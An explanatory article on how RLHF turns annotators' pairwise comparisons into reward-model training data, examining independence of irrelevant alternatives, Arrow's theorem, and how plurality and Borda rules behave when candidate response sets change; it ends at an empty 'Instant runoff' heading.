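# Independence of irrelevant alternatives when annotators compare different responses for each prompt

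## How annotators' comparisons become training data

Independence of irrelevant alternatives is the name of several related conditions in social choice theory, the mathematical study of how to combine people's differing preferences into one group decision. Roughly, each condition requires that a third option not change the verdict between two others. The economist Kenneth Arrow made one version famous in 1951, when he used it as an assumption in his impossibility theorem about voting.

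The same issue arises when companies train language models on human preferences. Annotators read a few of a model's responses to a prompt and mark which they like better, and training turns many thousands of these judgments into a measure of which responses the model should favour. Each prompt has its own small set of responses. If the model had produced a different set, the annotators would have compared different responses. So it matters whether the annotators' collective ranking of two responses depends on what else was in the set, or on opinions about responses that no annotator saw.

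### One prompt, from sampling to tuning

The standard procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), Lambert treats OpenAI's three-stage recipe for its InstructGPT model as canonical. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper that introduced the model, gives enough detail to follow a single prompt through the whole procedure.

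One of OpenAI's sample prompts asks for a short story about a bear who goes to the beach and befriends a seal. OpenAI had already trained GPT-3, a general text-predicting model, to answer requests, using answers that hired contractors wrote. The trained model writes several stories for the bear prompt. It chooses words partly at random, so the stories differ from one another, and a second batch would contain different stories. A prompt's candidate set is the group of responses sampled for it and available for comparison.

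OpenAI had a team of about 40 contractors rank between four and nine responses to each of about 33,000 prompts. A ranking of K responses contains K(K−1)/2 pairs, so four responses give 6 comparisons and nine give 36. Each comparison consists of the prompt, the preferred response and the lower-ranked one. When OpenAI's researchers shuffled all the pairs together, the reward model overfitted after a single pass over the data, because comparisons from the same ranking are strongly correlated. They fixed this by processing all of a prompt's pairs as one unit. Most of the responses came from a model trained on contractors' own answers and some came from later versions, so the source of the candidate sets changed during the project. Annotators can also choose between just two responses, which *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) describes as the typical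 format.

The pairs serve to fit a reward model, a trained function that gives any prompt and response a single score. In practice this is usually a language model with its final layer swapped for one that outputs a single number. The link between scores and comparisons is the Bradley-Terry model. If response *i* has score $r_i$ and response *j* has score $r_j$, the probability that an annotator prefers *i* is

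$$\Pr(i \text{ beats } j) = \sigma(r_i - r_j), \qquad \text{where } \sigma(t) = 1/(1+e^{-t}).$$

Equal scores give a probability of one half, a lead of 1 point gives about 73%, and a lead of 2 points gives about 88%. The probability depends only on the difference between the scores, so adding 5 to every score doesn't change it.

Training looks for scores that make the recorded choices as probable as possible. For a prompt $x$ with chosen response $y_c$ and rejected response $y_r$, the loss is

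$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big),$$

and the training run adjusts the model's parameters to reduce its average over all pairs. If the chosen response already leads by 1 point, the pair costs about 0.31. If it trails by 1 point, the pair costs about 1.31. The same parameters score every prompt, so a label on the bear story can also move scores elsewhere.

In the last stage, the language model writes fresh responses, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring responses more likely, with a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model. For an idealised, fully flexible model, Halpern and colleagues give a solution in which each response's new probability is proportional to its old probability times $e^{\beta r(x,y)}$, where β measures how strongly tuning favours high scores. Tuning can therefore turn a small difference in score into a large change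 in the odds. Suppose 12 annotators prefer one response and 11 prefer another. Fitted to that pair alone, the Bradley-Terry model scores the first response higher by ln(12/11), or about 0.087. Tuning then multiplies the odds in favour of the first response by about 2.4 if β is 10, and by about 78 if β is 50.

RLHF is now one stage of a longer process. Lambert describes it alongside reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check, and direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the language model on the pairs without building a separate reward model. Pairwise preferences are still widely used. *JudgmentBench* (2026) names them and rubrics (written scoring criteria) as the two dominant forms of supervision in domains without checkable answers. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) presents an open dataset of human comparisons and uses it to train Bradley-Terry reward models.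 It also tries newer generative reward models, which write a critique before they give a score. AI systems also supply a good deal of preference data, though according to Lambert the leading laboratories still guard human comparisons as a competitive advantage.

### Profiles and ways of counting them

Social choice theory usually starts from a profile, the list of every annotator's ranking of the responses. An aggregation rule turns a profile, or a set of comparisons, into a collective choice, ranking or score. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) uses a profile of 23 voters to show that well-known rules can give different results. The profile's three options, A, B and C, can stand for three bear stories.

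| Number of annotators | Ranking, best to worst |
|---|---|
| 4 | A, B, C |
| 4 | A, C, B |
| 9 | B, C, A |
| 4 | C, A, B |
| 2 | C, B, A |

Plurality counts only first places. Here A has 8, B has 9 and C has 6. In a majority comparison of two responses, the one that more annotators rank higher wins. A beats B by 12 to 11, B beats C by 13 to 10, and C beats A by 15 to 8.

The Borda score of a response is its average rate of winning against the other responses it is compared with. Textbooks often present it as the Borda count, in which a response earns one point each time an annotator ranks another response below it. With three responses, each annotator awards 2, 1 and 0 points, so 23 annotators can give a response at most 46 points. Dividing the response's total by 46 gives its winning rate.

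Developers lose some of the profile when they split rankings into pairs. They can still compute Borda scores and majority comparisons from the pairwise counts, but not how many first places each response received. Suppose that 8 annotators had ranked the stories ABC, 5 BCA, 4 CAB and 6 CBA. Every pairwise count, and therefore the Bradley-Terry loss, would be the same as for the table, but C would have 10 first places and B only 5, so plurality would pick C instead of B.

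### How preference data differs from an election

Most preference datasets don't contain even 23 complete rankings. *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF* (Dai and Fleisig, 2024) describes how preference annotation differs from the usual voting problem. An election has a fixed, finite list of candidates, and theorists often assume that each voter ranks all of them. A prompt has unlimited possible responses, and annotators see only samples. Each annotator judges a small part of the material, and each response reaches only a few annotators, who may not be representative of the wider population. Nothing guarantees which annotators label which responses.

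The aim also differs, because an election has to produce a winner or a short list of winners, while a reward model has to score responses that nobody has labelled. In an election, that would mean rating candidates who have not yet entered the race. For this reason, Dai and Fleisig treat a prompt and response as one alternative, even though annotators only compare responses to the same prompt. Halpern and colleagues mostly hold the prompt fixed and study its candidate responses, which makes the voting rules easier to apply.

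These differences change what it means to add a third option. New candidates enter an election only occasionally, but preference data always contains a small sample of the responses the model could have written, and any of the others could have been included. Dai and Fleisig conclude that a condition borrowed from voting theory has to distinguish the responses and annotators present in training from the full range of both. Some conditions may not carry over at all. For example, the requirement that a response ranked first by a majority of annotators should win has no obvious meaning when the output is a score for every response.

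Sparse labelling also hides disagreement. If a developer picks one of the 23 annotators at random to compare A with B, the dataset records a single label with no trace of the split, a win for A with probability 52% or a win for B with probability 48%. InstructGPT's contractors agreed with one another about 73% of the time. If they split in the same proportion on every pair of responses, that rate would correspond to a split of roughly 84 to 16. In practice, they surely agree almost unanimously on some pairs and divide evenly on others, but the average doesn't distinguish these cases. It also doesn't show whether the dissenters were careless or wanted something different from a bear story.

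### Where the judgments get combined

Annotators who disagree still contribute to one reward model, so their disagreements have to be reconciled somehow. Conitzer and colleagues want developers to do this openly, before training. In the basic procedure they start from, one annotator ranks the responses to each prompt, and that ranking goes directly into the reward model's training data. They propose having a jury rank the same responses instead. An aggregation rule chosen in advance would combine the jury's rankings into one collective ranking, and the reward model would be trained on that ranking.

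For the three bear stories, this means collecting 23 rankings and passing on one combined ranking. A fixed labelling budget would then cover far fewer prompts, but the developer has to state the rule for combining rankings, and outsiders can examine it. Conitzer and colleagues also sketch a version that combines judgments later. A model first learns to predict how annotators with given characteristics would rate a response, and a formula then combines the predicted ratings of a representative population.

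A cruder kind of explicit aggregation is already common. Halpern and colleagues report that many prominent projects reduce the labels on each pair to the majority's choice before fitting the reward model. A 12 to 11 split then looks the same in the data as a 23 to 0 split. They note that in an idealised setting this amounts to the Copeland rule, which ranks responses by how many majority comparisons they win.

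Otherwise, minimising the loss reconciles the conflicting comparisons by fitting one score per response to all of them. In the 23-annotator profile, the 12 to 11 result taken alone implies that A should score 0.09 above B, and the 13 to 10 result implies that B should score 0.26 above C. Together, these would put A 0.35 above C. But C beats A by 15 to 8, which implies that C should score 0.63 above A. No three scores can match all these gaps, so minimising the loss produces a compromise, which under ideal conditions ranks the responses by their Borda scores.

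Whether this is a fault depends on why annotators disagree. The Bradley-Terry model assumes that annotators are interchangeable judges of one underlying quality who sometimes make mistakes. If so, conflicting labels are noise, and pooling them is statistically sound. Halpern and colleagues accept that the approach has worked well on tasks where evaluators largely agree. They object to it for prompts on which people want different things, because using the fitted score then means resolving a conflict of values by a rule that the developer may never have considered. Conitzer and colleagues call this kind of aggregation "rather intransparent or flawed".

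Choosing the rule openly would answer the complaint about transparency, but it would not by itself stop the result from depending on which responses were sampled, because a jury can rank only the responses it sees. If the model had written a fourth bear story, the jury would have ranked that one too, and whether A still ranked above B could depend on the rule.

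## Four conditions called independence, and the case for and against them

Adding a fourth bear story would change the candidate set. If annotators instead changed their minds about story C, the set would stay the same but the profile would change. Either change could alter the collective order of A and B. Theorists have used the name "independence of irrelevant alternatives" for conditions that forbid the first change from affecting that order, conditions that forbid the second from doing so, and a condition on probabilities. A method can satisfy one of these conditions and fail another.

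### Definitions

For a profile $P$ and a candidate set $S$, let $P|_S$ be $P$ with every response outside $S$ removed, and let $C(S,P)$ be the response, or tied responses, that a rule chooses from $S$.

Independence of infeasible alternatives keeps the set fixed and lets opinions about everything outside it vary. If two profiles agree on the responses in $S$, the result for $S$ is the same:

$$P|_S = P'|_S \;\Rightarrow\; C(S,P) = C(S,P').$$

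If the model wrote only stories A and B, the choice between them must not depend on what the annotators would have thought of a story C that it never wrote.

This is Condition 3 in Arrow's 1950 paper *A Difficulty in the Concept of Social Welfare*, which introduced the impossibility theorem. The clearer name comes from Peter Fishburn's work in the 1970s.

Pairwise independence also concerns a change of opinions, but it applies to rules that produce a whole collective ranking, $F(P)$. For every pair of responses $x$ and $y$,

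$$P|_{\{x,y\}} = P'|_{\{x,y\}} \;\Rightarrow\; F(P)|_{\{x,y\}} = F(P')|_{\{x,y\}}.$$

Suppose the nine annotators who rank the stories BCA come to prefer C to B. Nobody has changed their mind about A and B, so the collective order of A and B must stay the same.

This has become the standard form of Arrow's condition, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014). The entry warns against a similar version that checks only whether each person ranks $x$ at least as high as $y$, and so treats a unanimous tie the same as a unanimous preference for $x$. A developer who lets annotators mark ties and replaces an old style of response only if they strictly prefer the new one would violate this faulty version but not pairwise independence.

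Pairwise independence also lets a rule consider facts about the alternatives. In the encyclopedia's example, one policy moves money from rich Peter to poor Paul, and another moves money from Peter to Paul when Peter is the poor one. Paul approves and Peter objects both times, yet a rule may accept the first transfer and reject the second without violating the condition. Similarly, when annotators are split between two responses, a developer could rank the more accurate one higher.

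Contraction consistency keeps opinions fixed and changes the set. A response chosen from a set $T$ is still chosen from any smaller set $S$ that contains it:

$$x \in C(T,P) \text{ and } x \in S \subseteq T \;\Rightarrow\; x \in C(S,P).$$

Suppose a jury chooses A from A, B and C. If the model had not written C, the jury would still have to choose A from A and B.

The statistician Herman Chernoff proposed this condition in 1954 as a requirement of rational decisions, and the economist Amartya Sen later labelled it property α.

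The constant-ratio condition is about probabilities. Let $p_S(x)$ be the probability of choosing $x$ from $S$. For any two sets $S$ and $T$ that both contain $x$ and $y$, and provided that no probability is zero,

$$\frac{p_S(x)}{p_S(y)} = \frac{p_T(x)}{p_T(y)}.$$

Suppose an annotator chooses A twice as often as B when shown only those two. If the annotator chooses C 40% of the time when shown all three, A must get 40% and B 20%.

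The psychologist R. Duncan Luce proposed this condition in 1959. It is equivalent to giving each response a positive value $v$ and choosing each response with probability proportional to its value. With two responses and $v = e^{r}$, this gives the Bradley-Terry model. Several models of choice from larger sets assume the same condition.

Under the constant-ratio condition, the most probable choice from a set is also the most probable choice from any smaller set that contains it, so the condition implies contraction consistency for the most probable choice. The reverse does not hold. If removing C changes the ratio of A's probability to B's from 2:1 to 9:1, A is still the most probable choice, but the ratio has changed.

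### The confusion in Arrow's illustrations

Arrow introduced Condition 3 with an example in which a candidate dies after voters have submitted complete rankings. He argued that officials should strike out the candidate's name and use the remaining rankings, because the result should not depend on whether the candidate died before or after polling day.

Arrow's second illustration is a club election in which first to fourth place earn 4, 3, 2 and 1 points. Two voters rank the candidates *x, y, z, w* and a third ranks them *z, w, x, y*. The totals are 10 for *x*, 8 for *z*, 7 for *y* and 5 for *w*, so *x* wins. If *y* withdraws and the club recounts with 3, 2 and 1 points, *x* and *z* tie with 7 each. Arrow found this unreasonable, especially because all three voters prefer *x* to *y*.

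In both stories the set of candidates changes while the voters' opinions stay the same. Condition 3 is about what happens when the opinions change and the set stays the same. The club's recount satisfies this condition, because the new totals depend only on how the voters rank *x*, *z* and *w*.

The club could violate Condition 3 by keeping the original totals and just crossing out *y*. Then *x* still wins by 10 to 8. But *z* would have won by 10 to 9 if the first two voters had put *y* last and the third had put *y* just above *x*, even though no voter's ranking of *x*, *z* and *w* would have changed.

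| What the club does after *y* leaves | Result with the original rankings | Result if only the opinions about *y* differ |
|---|---|---|
| Counts again among *x*, *z* and *w* | *x* and *z* tie | *x* and *z* tie |
| Keeps the original totals | *x* wins | *z* wins |

Even the recount doesn't violate contraction consistency, since *x* is still one of the winners. It violates a companion condition, Sen's property β, which requires that two candidates who tie for first place in a small set either both win or both lose in any larger set that contains it.

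Jean-Marie Blin also pointed out that a candidate's death does not fit the premise of Arrow's condition unless voters' preferences depend on who is running. The Stanford Encyclopedia cites Hansson (1973) for the charge that Arrow mixed up two conditions, and Bordes and Tideman (1991) for the contrary view. Arrow knew the difference, since he wrote shortly after the illustrations that Condition 1, which requires a single social ordering, concerns changes in the set of alternatives, and that Condition 3 concerns changes in individual values. A charitable reading is that he already had the single ordering in mind when he chose his examples, since a method that satisfies both conditions would handle the club election as he wanted.

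### From candidate sets to pairs

The connection between the conditions depends on that single ordering. Suppose that, for each profile, a rule must use one transitive ranking of the responses and pick the highest-ranked response in each set. Pairwise independence then follows in three steps.

1. The choice from {A, B} shows how the collective ranking orders A and B. If the rule picks A alone, A ranks higher, and if it picks both, they tie.
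2. By independence of infeasible alternatives, applied to the set {A, B}, this choice depends only on how the annotators rank A and B.
3. So the collective order of A and B depends only on how the annotators rank A and B.

Conversely, a ranking that satisfies pairwise independence also satisfies the condition for larger sets, because the highest-ranked response in a set depends only on how the ranking orders the pairs inside that set.

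The first step assumes that every pair counts as a candidate set. Arrow wrote of "a given set", which could mean one particular set or any set. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Arrow's Theorem* explain that the impossibility theorem needs the second reading, which is more restrictive for preference data. Under the first reading, if contractors rank one set of nine responses, a developer can satisfy independence by ignoring opinions about everything outside that set, however much the other seven responses in it affect the order of A and B.

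The steps also assume a single ranking. If a rule always picks exactly one response, contraction consistency across all sets is enough to produce that ranking. The response chosen from the full set ranks first because, by contraction consistency, the rule also chooses it from every smaller set that contains it. The response chosen from the remaining ones ranks second, and so on. If the rule allows ties, property β is also needed.

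### Arrow's theorem

The modern version of the theorem has five premises about a rule that turns profiles into collective rankings:

- Unrestricted domain: the rule gives a result for every possible profile, including profiles with ties.
- Social ordering: the result is always a complete and transitive ranking, possibly with ties, and never a cycle.
- Weak Pareto: if every annotator strictly prefers $x$ to $y$, the collective ranking puts $x$ strictly above $y$.
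- Nondictatorship: there is no annotator whose strict preferences always become the collective ones, whatever everyone else prefers.
- Pairwise independence.

If there are at least three responses and a finite number of annotators, no rule satisfies all five.

Arrow's 1950 paper gives a proof for two people and three alternatives, and a simplified version shows how the proof uses independence. Suppose Ruth and Omar rank stories A, B and C without ties. If Ruth prefers A to B and Omar prefers B to A, pairwise independence requires the collective order of A and B to be the same wherever each of them places C.

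Such disagreements can't all end in ties if the combined ranking is transitive. Suppose Ruth ranks the stories ABC and Omar ranks them CAB. Both prefer A to B, so A must rank strictly above B. They disagree about A and C, and about B and C, so if every disagreement ended in a tie, A would tie with C and C with B. By transitivity, A would then tie with B, which contradicts A ranking strictly above B.

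So at least one disagreement must have a winner. Suppose Ruth gets her way when she prefers A to B and Omar prefers B to A. Now let Ruth rank ABC and Omar BCA. The collective ranking puts A above B because Ruth wins that disagreement, and B above C because they agree. By transitivity, A is above C. Ruth prefers A to C and Omar prefers C to A, so Ruth has won this disagreement too. By pairwise independence, she wins it wherever either of them ranks B. Similar profiles extend her victories to the remaining pairs, until she wins every disagreement and is a dictator.

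Restricting the possible profiles can remove the conflict. Duncan Black showed in 1948 that majority comparisons never form a cycle if an odd number of voters judge the options along a common scale. Each voter must have a favourite point on the scale and like options less the further they are from it in either direction. If annotators cared only about a story's length, and each had an ideal length, majority comparisons could satisfy the other four premises. Annotators who also care about humour, accuracy and tone may well produce profiles that don't fit one scale.

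Relaxing the ranking requirement helps less. If strict preferences must be transitive but ties need not be, the remaining rules give power to a fixed group. The group gets its way when all its members agree, and each member can block a strict preference he or she opposes. Conitzer and colleagues conclude from the literature on the theorem that avoiding dictators, oligarchies and vetoes requires weakening independence, so that opinions about other responses can affect the order of A and B.

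### Separate verdicts or one score per response

In the profile of 23 annotators, majorities prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. A developer that only needs an answer for each pair can keep these three verdicts. Each verdict depends only on the annotators' opinions of the two stories in that pair, so independence of infeasible alternatives holds for every pair. The verdicts form a cycle, which is a problem only for someone who needs a ranking.

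The developer can also pick a winner from the full set of three using only the annotators' rankings of those three, and the condition then holds for that set as well. But the developer gives up consistency between sets. Whichever story wins the three-way choice, a majority prefers another story to it, so removing the third story would change the result. Opinions about the third story can also affect which of the other two wins the three-way choice. Conitzer and colleagues note that a theorem similar to Arrow's holds for rules that choose only a winner, so doing without a full ranking doesn't remove every difficulty.

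A reward model gives A, B and C one number each, so its ranking is always transitive and can't contain a cycle. It therefore satisfies social ordering whatever the labels are. If the method of fitting the scores also accepts any profile, respects unanimous preferences and has no dictator, Arrow's theorem implies that there is some profile and some pair of responses whose order would change if annotators changed only their opinions about other responses.

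A Bradley-Terry reward model can violate Arrow's condition even though its scores satisfy Luce's constant-ratio condition. Once training has fixed the scores, the ratio $e^{r_A}/e^{r_B}$ is the same whichever other responses are available. But a change in annotators' opinions about C can change the values of $r_A$ and $r_B$ that training produces.

The theorem shows only that troublesome profiles exist. How often they occur in preference data has to be measured. The theorem also assumes that the rule receives complete rankings from a fixed group of people, so it does not cover the further effects of comparing some responses more often than others or leaving some out.

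### Mishra's application to human feedback

Mishra (2023), in *AI Alignment and Social Choice*, applies Arrow's theorem to RLHF. He models annotators as voters and sequences of prompts and responses as the alternatives, and concludes that no unique voting rule can align a model while treating annotators equally. He recommends that developers disclose their voting rules and build models for specific groups of users.

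The basic application of Arrow's theorem is reasonable, because a reward model's output is transitive. But Mishra's statement of the theorem lists only Pareto, independence, transitivity and nondictatorship, and leaves out unrestricted domain. Without that premise the theorem is false, as Black's result shows. Mishra defines profiles so broadly that he may have assumed the premise, but the omission matters for his recommendations, because people in a narrow group of users may have similar preferences.

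The conclusion about uniqueness doesn't follow from the theorem either. Arrow showed that no rule satisfies all the premises, not that several acceptable rules exist and none is uniquely correct. Many rules treat annotators equally, and the theorem doesn't exclude them if we give up pairwise independence. Mishra himself notes in a footnote that nondictatorship is much weaker than equal treatment.

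He illustrates the variety of rules with three groups of annotators: 30% rank the options 1, 2, 3, 45% rank them 2, 3, 1, and 25% rank them 3, 1, 2. He reports that plurality selects option 1 and that a majority rule selects option 2. These winners appear to be swapped, since option 2 has the most first places. Option 1 wins with 55% if option 3, the least popular, is dropped and its supporters' votes pass to their second choice. With the winners corrected, the example still shows that two familiar rules can disagree.

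That disagreement is enough to support Mishra's recommendation on transparency, and Arrow's theorem adds little. If different rules give different results and developers keep their rules private, outsiders can't tell how much the rule contributed to a model's behaviour. But the recommendation assumes developers have a voting rule they can describe, and most of them combine the judgments implicitly by minimising a loss.

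The advice to build models for narrow groups rests on a different theorem. Sen proved that a rule which accepts every profile and respects unanimous preferences can't also give each of two people the final say over a pair of alternatives that is that person's private concern. Mishra's example has three possible outputs: (1) a political party is fascist, (2) it is not fascist, or (3) its agenda is complicated. An annotator hostile to the party ranks them 3, 1, 2 from best to worst, and another annotator ranks them 2, 3, 1. Output 2 satisfies every requirement Mishra applies, although he finds an inconsistency. The second annotator may insist on 2 over 3, both annotators prefer 3 to 1, and they don't both prefer any other output to 2. Sen's cycle would appear if the second annotator ranked the outputs 1, 2, 3, because the first could then insist on 3 over 1, the second could insist on 2 over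 3, and both would prefer 1 to 2.

Sen's theorem itself is sound, but it is about one collective choice that binds everyone, so it doesn't prevent a system from giving different users different responses. It does apply to small groups, since two people and three outputs are enough for a conflict. A narrow group avoids the conflict only if its members' preferences are sufficiently alike or if they claim no private say over the outputs. Mishra also writes that any model built with RLHF will be misaligned with every user in some respect, but the theorem guarantees only that some preference profiles produce a conflict.

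### Opinions that nobody observed

If a developer has to give up one of Arrow's premises, independence is the obvious candidate, so it matters how well justified the condition is. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, surprisingly little has been written to justify it. Many critics have argued against it since the 1950s.

Arrow's main argument after the dead candidate, in the 1963 edition of his book, was that society can in principle observe people's preferences among the available options, but not their preferences about unavailable ones. A method therefore shouldn't rely on preferences about unavailable options. This sounds like common sense for language models. Nobody asked the annotators about a bear story that the model didn't write, so a method that needed their opinions of it would have to rely on invented ones.

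The argument supports independence of infeasible alternatives for the responses that annotators saw. It doesn't support pairwise independence, which also forbids using their opinions about the other responses in the same set. The encyclopedia gives an example from the political scientist Gerry Mackie about the 2000 US presidential election. Under pairwise independence, the collective order of Gore and Bush couldn't depend on what voters thought of Abraham Lincoln, which seems right. It also couldn't depend on what they thought of Ralph Nader, who was on the ballot and whose support was as easy to observe as anyone's.

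Observed opinions about a third response can also be good evidence if the annotators are trying to judge something that has a correct answer. Suppose B wins 90 of 100 comparisons with C, A wins 60 of 100 comparisons with C, and only one annotator has compared A with B directly, choosing A. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the odds of B beating C are 9 to 1 and the odds of A beating C are 3 to 2. Dividing the first by the second gives odds of 6 to 1 that B beats A, so the one label favoring A had about a 14% chance of occurring. A method that could use only direct comparisons of A and B would ignore the 200 comparisons with C and rank A first because of that one label.

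This reply is convincing for questions such as which of two programs has fewer faults, if the errors follow something like the Bradley-Terry model. It is much less convincing on matters of taste, where there may be no correct order of A and B for the comparisons with C to reveal.

The word "infeasible" also fits language models poorly. Lincoln could not have taken office in 2001, but a model may later write a response that it didn't write the first time. And a developer can usually generate a missing response and ask annotators what they think of it.

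### What third responses reveal about strength of preference

A second argument is that opinions about C have no bearing on a choice between A and B, even if someone has recorded them. Arrow reasoned that such opinions could only add information about how strongly people prefer A to B, and he saw no meaningful way to compare the strength of different people's preferences. The economist Clifford Hildreth replied in 1953 that any method without a dictator settles conflicts between people, and so already weighs one person's preferences against another's.

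In *Individual and Social Welfare*, Pearce (2021) tells a story about five kindergarten children to argue for using this information. Four prefer option *x* to option *y*, and the fifth prefers *y*. Given only that, *x* looks better. Then we learn that *x* gives the four children a choice of 1,001 toys instead of 1,000, while the fifth child has an illness that she will survive only under *y*. Nobody's ranking has changed, but any sympathetic person would switch to *y*. A ranking of only two options can't show how much more the fifth child has at stake. Pearce argues that when there are more options, where the others fall in each ranking gives at least a hint of this.

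He reports an illustration from the economist Piotr Dworczak, based on the judgment of Solomon. Two women claim a baby, and the options are to give it to the first woman, give it to the second, or cut it in half. Each woman most wants the baby herself. If only one of them would rather see her rival get the baby than see it cut in half, Solomon infers that she cares for the child and gives it to her. The women's rankings of the first two options are the same whichever woman that is, so pairwise independence would require Solomon to rank those two options the same way in both cases.

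Pearce then builds a general argument from Arrow's theorem. He imagines a sympathetic observer who has to rank the alternatives after learning everyone's rankings, but who doesn't know what each alternative would be like for each person. She considers every possible state of affairs $\omega$ and how good she would judge alternative $x$ to be in it, $u_\omega(x)$. Once she learns the profile $P$, she adds up the values over the set $\Omega_P$ of states that fit it:

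$$V(x \mid P) = \sum_{\omega \in \Omega_P} u_\omega(x).$$

These totals give a ranking for every profile. Pearce assumes that if everyone prefers *x* to *y*, the observer does too in each state, so *x* has the higher total. If she treats people symmetrically, nobody is a dictator. She then meets all of Arrow's other premises, so she must violate pairwise independence. Pearce concludes that satisfying independence is a sign of irrationality and that the theorem is a warning against throwing away information.

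The derivation is valid, but it proves only that the observer's order of some pair will sometimes depend on other alternatives. It doesn't determine how much those alternatives should affect her order, or even in which direction. That depends on her beliefs about what people's rankings mean, and two equally rational observers could interpret the same ranking differently.

A specific way of using the information therefore needs its own defence. One proposal lets the order of A and B depend on how each voter ranks them and on how many alternatives that voter places between them. According to the Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Arrow impossibility theorem*, the Borda count satisfies this weaker condition along with unrestricted domain and Pareto. Sen, whom Pearce quotes, was cautious about counting the alternatives in between. Depending on which alternatives happen to be available, a voter may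 rank several between two that they value almost equally and none between two that they value very differently.

Sen's caution applies especially to sampled responses. If the model writes five similar stories that an annotator ranks between A and B, the gap between A and B looks large. If another batch contains no such stories, the gap looks small, even though the annotator is the same. The number of responses between A and B depends on both the annotator's preferences and what the model tends to write, and the ranking alone doesn't separate the two.

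Developers can also measure strength of preference by asking annotators how much better one response is than another. Pearce accepts a version of independence in the mathematician John Nash's theory of bargaining because each option there already comes with a number for its value to each person, so comparisons with other options add no information. Annotators' answers about strength would bring a dataset closer to having such numbers, but a developer would still have to decide whether one annotator's "much better" means the same as another's.

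### Whoever picks the candidates could steer the result

The remaining argument for independence is that without it, whoever chooses the other options can influence the result for A and B. In preference annotation, the developer chooses the models that write the responses, the number of samples and the filters that discard some of them. Even if the developer doesn't intend to influence the result, random sampling could affect it, which is the sort of accident Arrow objected to in the case of the dead candidate.

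This is mainly an argument for contraction consistency, because it concerns changes in the set. Pairwise independence alone doesn't provide the protection. Majority comparisons satisfy it, yet the order of the votes can decide the outcome. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives an example in which majorities prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. If an organiser first holds votes on {A, B} and {B, C}, A and B go forward, and A wins the vote between them. If the organiser starts with {A, C} and {B, C} instead, C and B go forward, and B wins. Arrow later argued for a transitive ranking because it would make the result independent of the path taken to reach it.

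Pearce answers the case of the dead candidate with an observer who violates Arrow's condition on opinions but satisfies contraction consistency. If the winner dies, she still uses what the voters said about the winner to choose among the survivors. If a losing candidate dies, the winner stays in place, because she has already ranked everyone with the full information. This works because the voters ranked the candidate before the death. If the model never wrote story C, nobody ranked it, so the observer has less information and could order A and B differently for that reason alone.

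Voters may also manipulate the result by misreporting their preferences, for example by ranking a strong rival to their favorite last. The encyclopedia quotes the political scientist Iain McLean's view that methods which violate independence are grossly open to this. The danger seems smaller with annotators who are paid to follow instructions, since they usually have little to gain from the final ranking. It could be serious if interest groups took part in a public process.

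The objection to the argument from steering is that an additional option can inform the person choosing. Sen's example is a polite guest who won't take the last apple from a basket but will take one if another is left. Similarly, suppose an annotator comparing a language model's answers to a medical question prefers a confident answer to a cautious one. The annotator then reads a third response, which mentions a dangerous drug interaction that neither answer covers, and now prefers the cautious one. This change of mind is sensible, and requiring the annotator to choose as before would mean preferring the less informed judgment.

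The annotator's choices violate contraction consistency but not pairwise independence. Blin's exception applies because the additional response has changed the annotator's ranking of the first two, so the profile is different and the collective ranking may change too. A dataset that records only the final choices won't show whether a third response changed the annotators' opinions of A and B or only how the method combined them. A developer could find out by showing some annotators the pair alone and others the full set, then comparing how each group ranks A and B.

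## Plurality, Borda and majority rules tested on changing candidate sets

Even if reading story C changes no annotator's view of A and B, C can still affect the collective order of A and B through the rule that combines the rankings. Readers can check this by hand in the 23-annotator profile, in which 4 annotators rank the stories ABC, 4 rank them ACB, 9 BCA, 4 CAB and 2 CBA.

The result depends on both the rule and which responses the developer counts. As in Arrow's club election, a developer can recount using only the candidate set or keep the totals from a larger pool. Developers can easily do the second without noticing. For example, if annotators rank nine responses and a safety filter then discards four, the other five may keep their original scores.

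### Plurality

Plurality satisfies independence of infeasible alternatives if the developer counts only the sampled responses. When the model writes only A and B, each annotator votes for the story they rank higher, and A wins by 12 to 11 regardless of what the annotators think of C.

Plurality still fails contraction consistency. When the model also writes C, 8 annotators rank A first, 9 rank B first and 6 rank C first, so B wins. Without C, A wins 12 to 11, because 4 of the 6 annotators who ranked C first prefer A to B and the other 2 prefer B to A.

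Counting over the larger pool fixes this failure but causes another. Suppose the candidate set is A and B, but the annotators have also ranked C, and the developer keeps the first-place totals from all three stories. B leads A by 9 to 8. If the 4 annotators who ranked the stories CAB move C to last place, their ranking becomes ABC and A leads by 12 to 9. Two of them changing their rankings would have been enough to put A ahead. Independence of infeasible alternatives fails because the leader changed although nobody changed their view of A against B and C is not in the candidate set.

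In return, the developer gets a single ranking of the pool, with B first, A second and C third. Picking the highest-ranked response from any smaller set satisfies contraction consistency, so B still wins when C is removed.

The same change of opinion reverses the collective order of A and B even when C is a candidate, which violates pairwise independence. So plurality on the sampled responses satisfies only one of Arrow's two versions of the condition.

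### Borda

Sen named the two ways of counting Borda scores. The narrow Borda rule computes scores on the available set, and the broad rule computes them on the full set.

With all three stories included, A has 20 points (12 wins over B and 8 over C), B has 24 (11 over A and 13 over C), and C has 25 (15 over A and 10 over B), so C wins. If the model had not written A, the narrow rule would give B 13 points and C 10. B would then win, so the rule fails contraction consistency. C led in the full count because it got 15 points from comparisons with A, while B got only 11.

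Under the broad rule, B ranks above A by 24 to 20 even when they are the only two candidates, although 12 of the 23 annotators prefer A to B. If the 9 BCA annotators switch to BAC, A gains 9 points and rises to 29, while B stays at 24. A then ranks above B because annotators changed their minds about A and C. A would also rank above B if only five of the nine switched.

The narrow rule can go wrong even when the majority comparisons form no cycle. Suppose that 12 annotators rank the stories ABC and 11 rank them BCA. A majority ranks A first, so A beats each of the other stories by 12 to 11. But B wins the Borda count with 34 points, against 24 for A and 11 for C. Without C, A would win by 12 to 11. Every annotator ranks C below B, but each BCA annotator puts it between B and A, which gives B a lead of 2 points over A. Each ABC annotator gives A a lead of only 1 point over B.

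Under ideal conditions, a reward model ranks responses by their Borda scores. In use, it resembles the broad rule, because its learned scores stay the same whichever responses a developer later uses it to compare.

### Instant runoff

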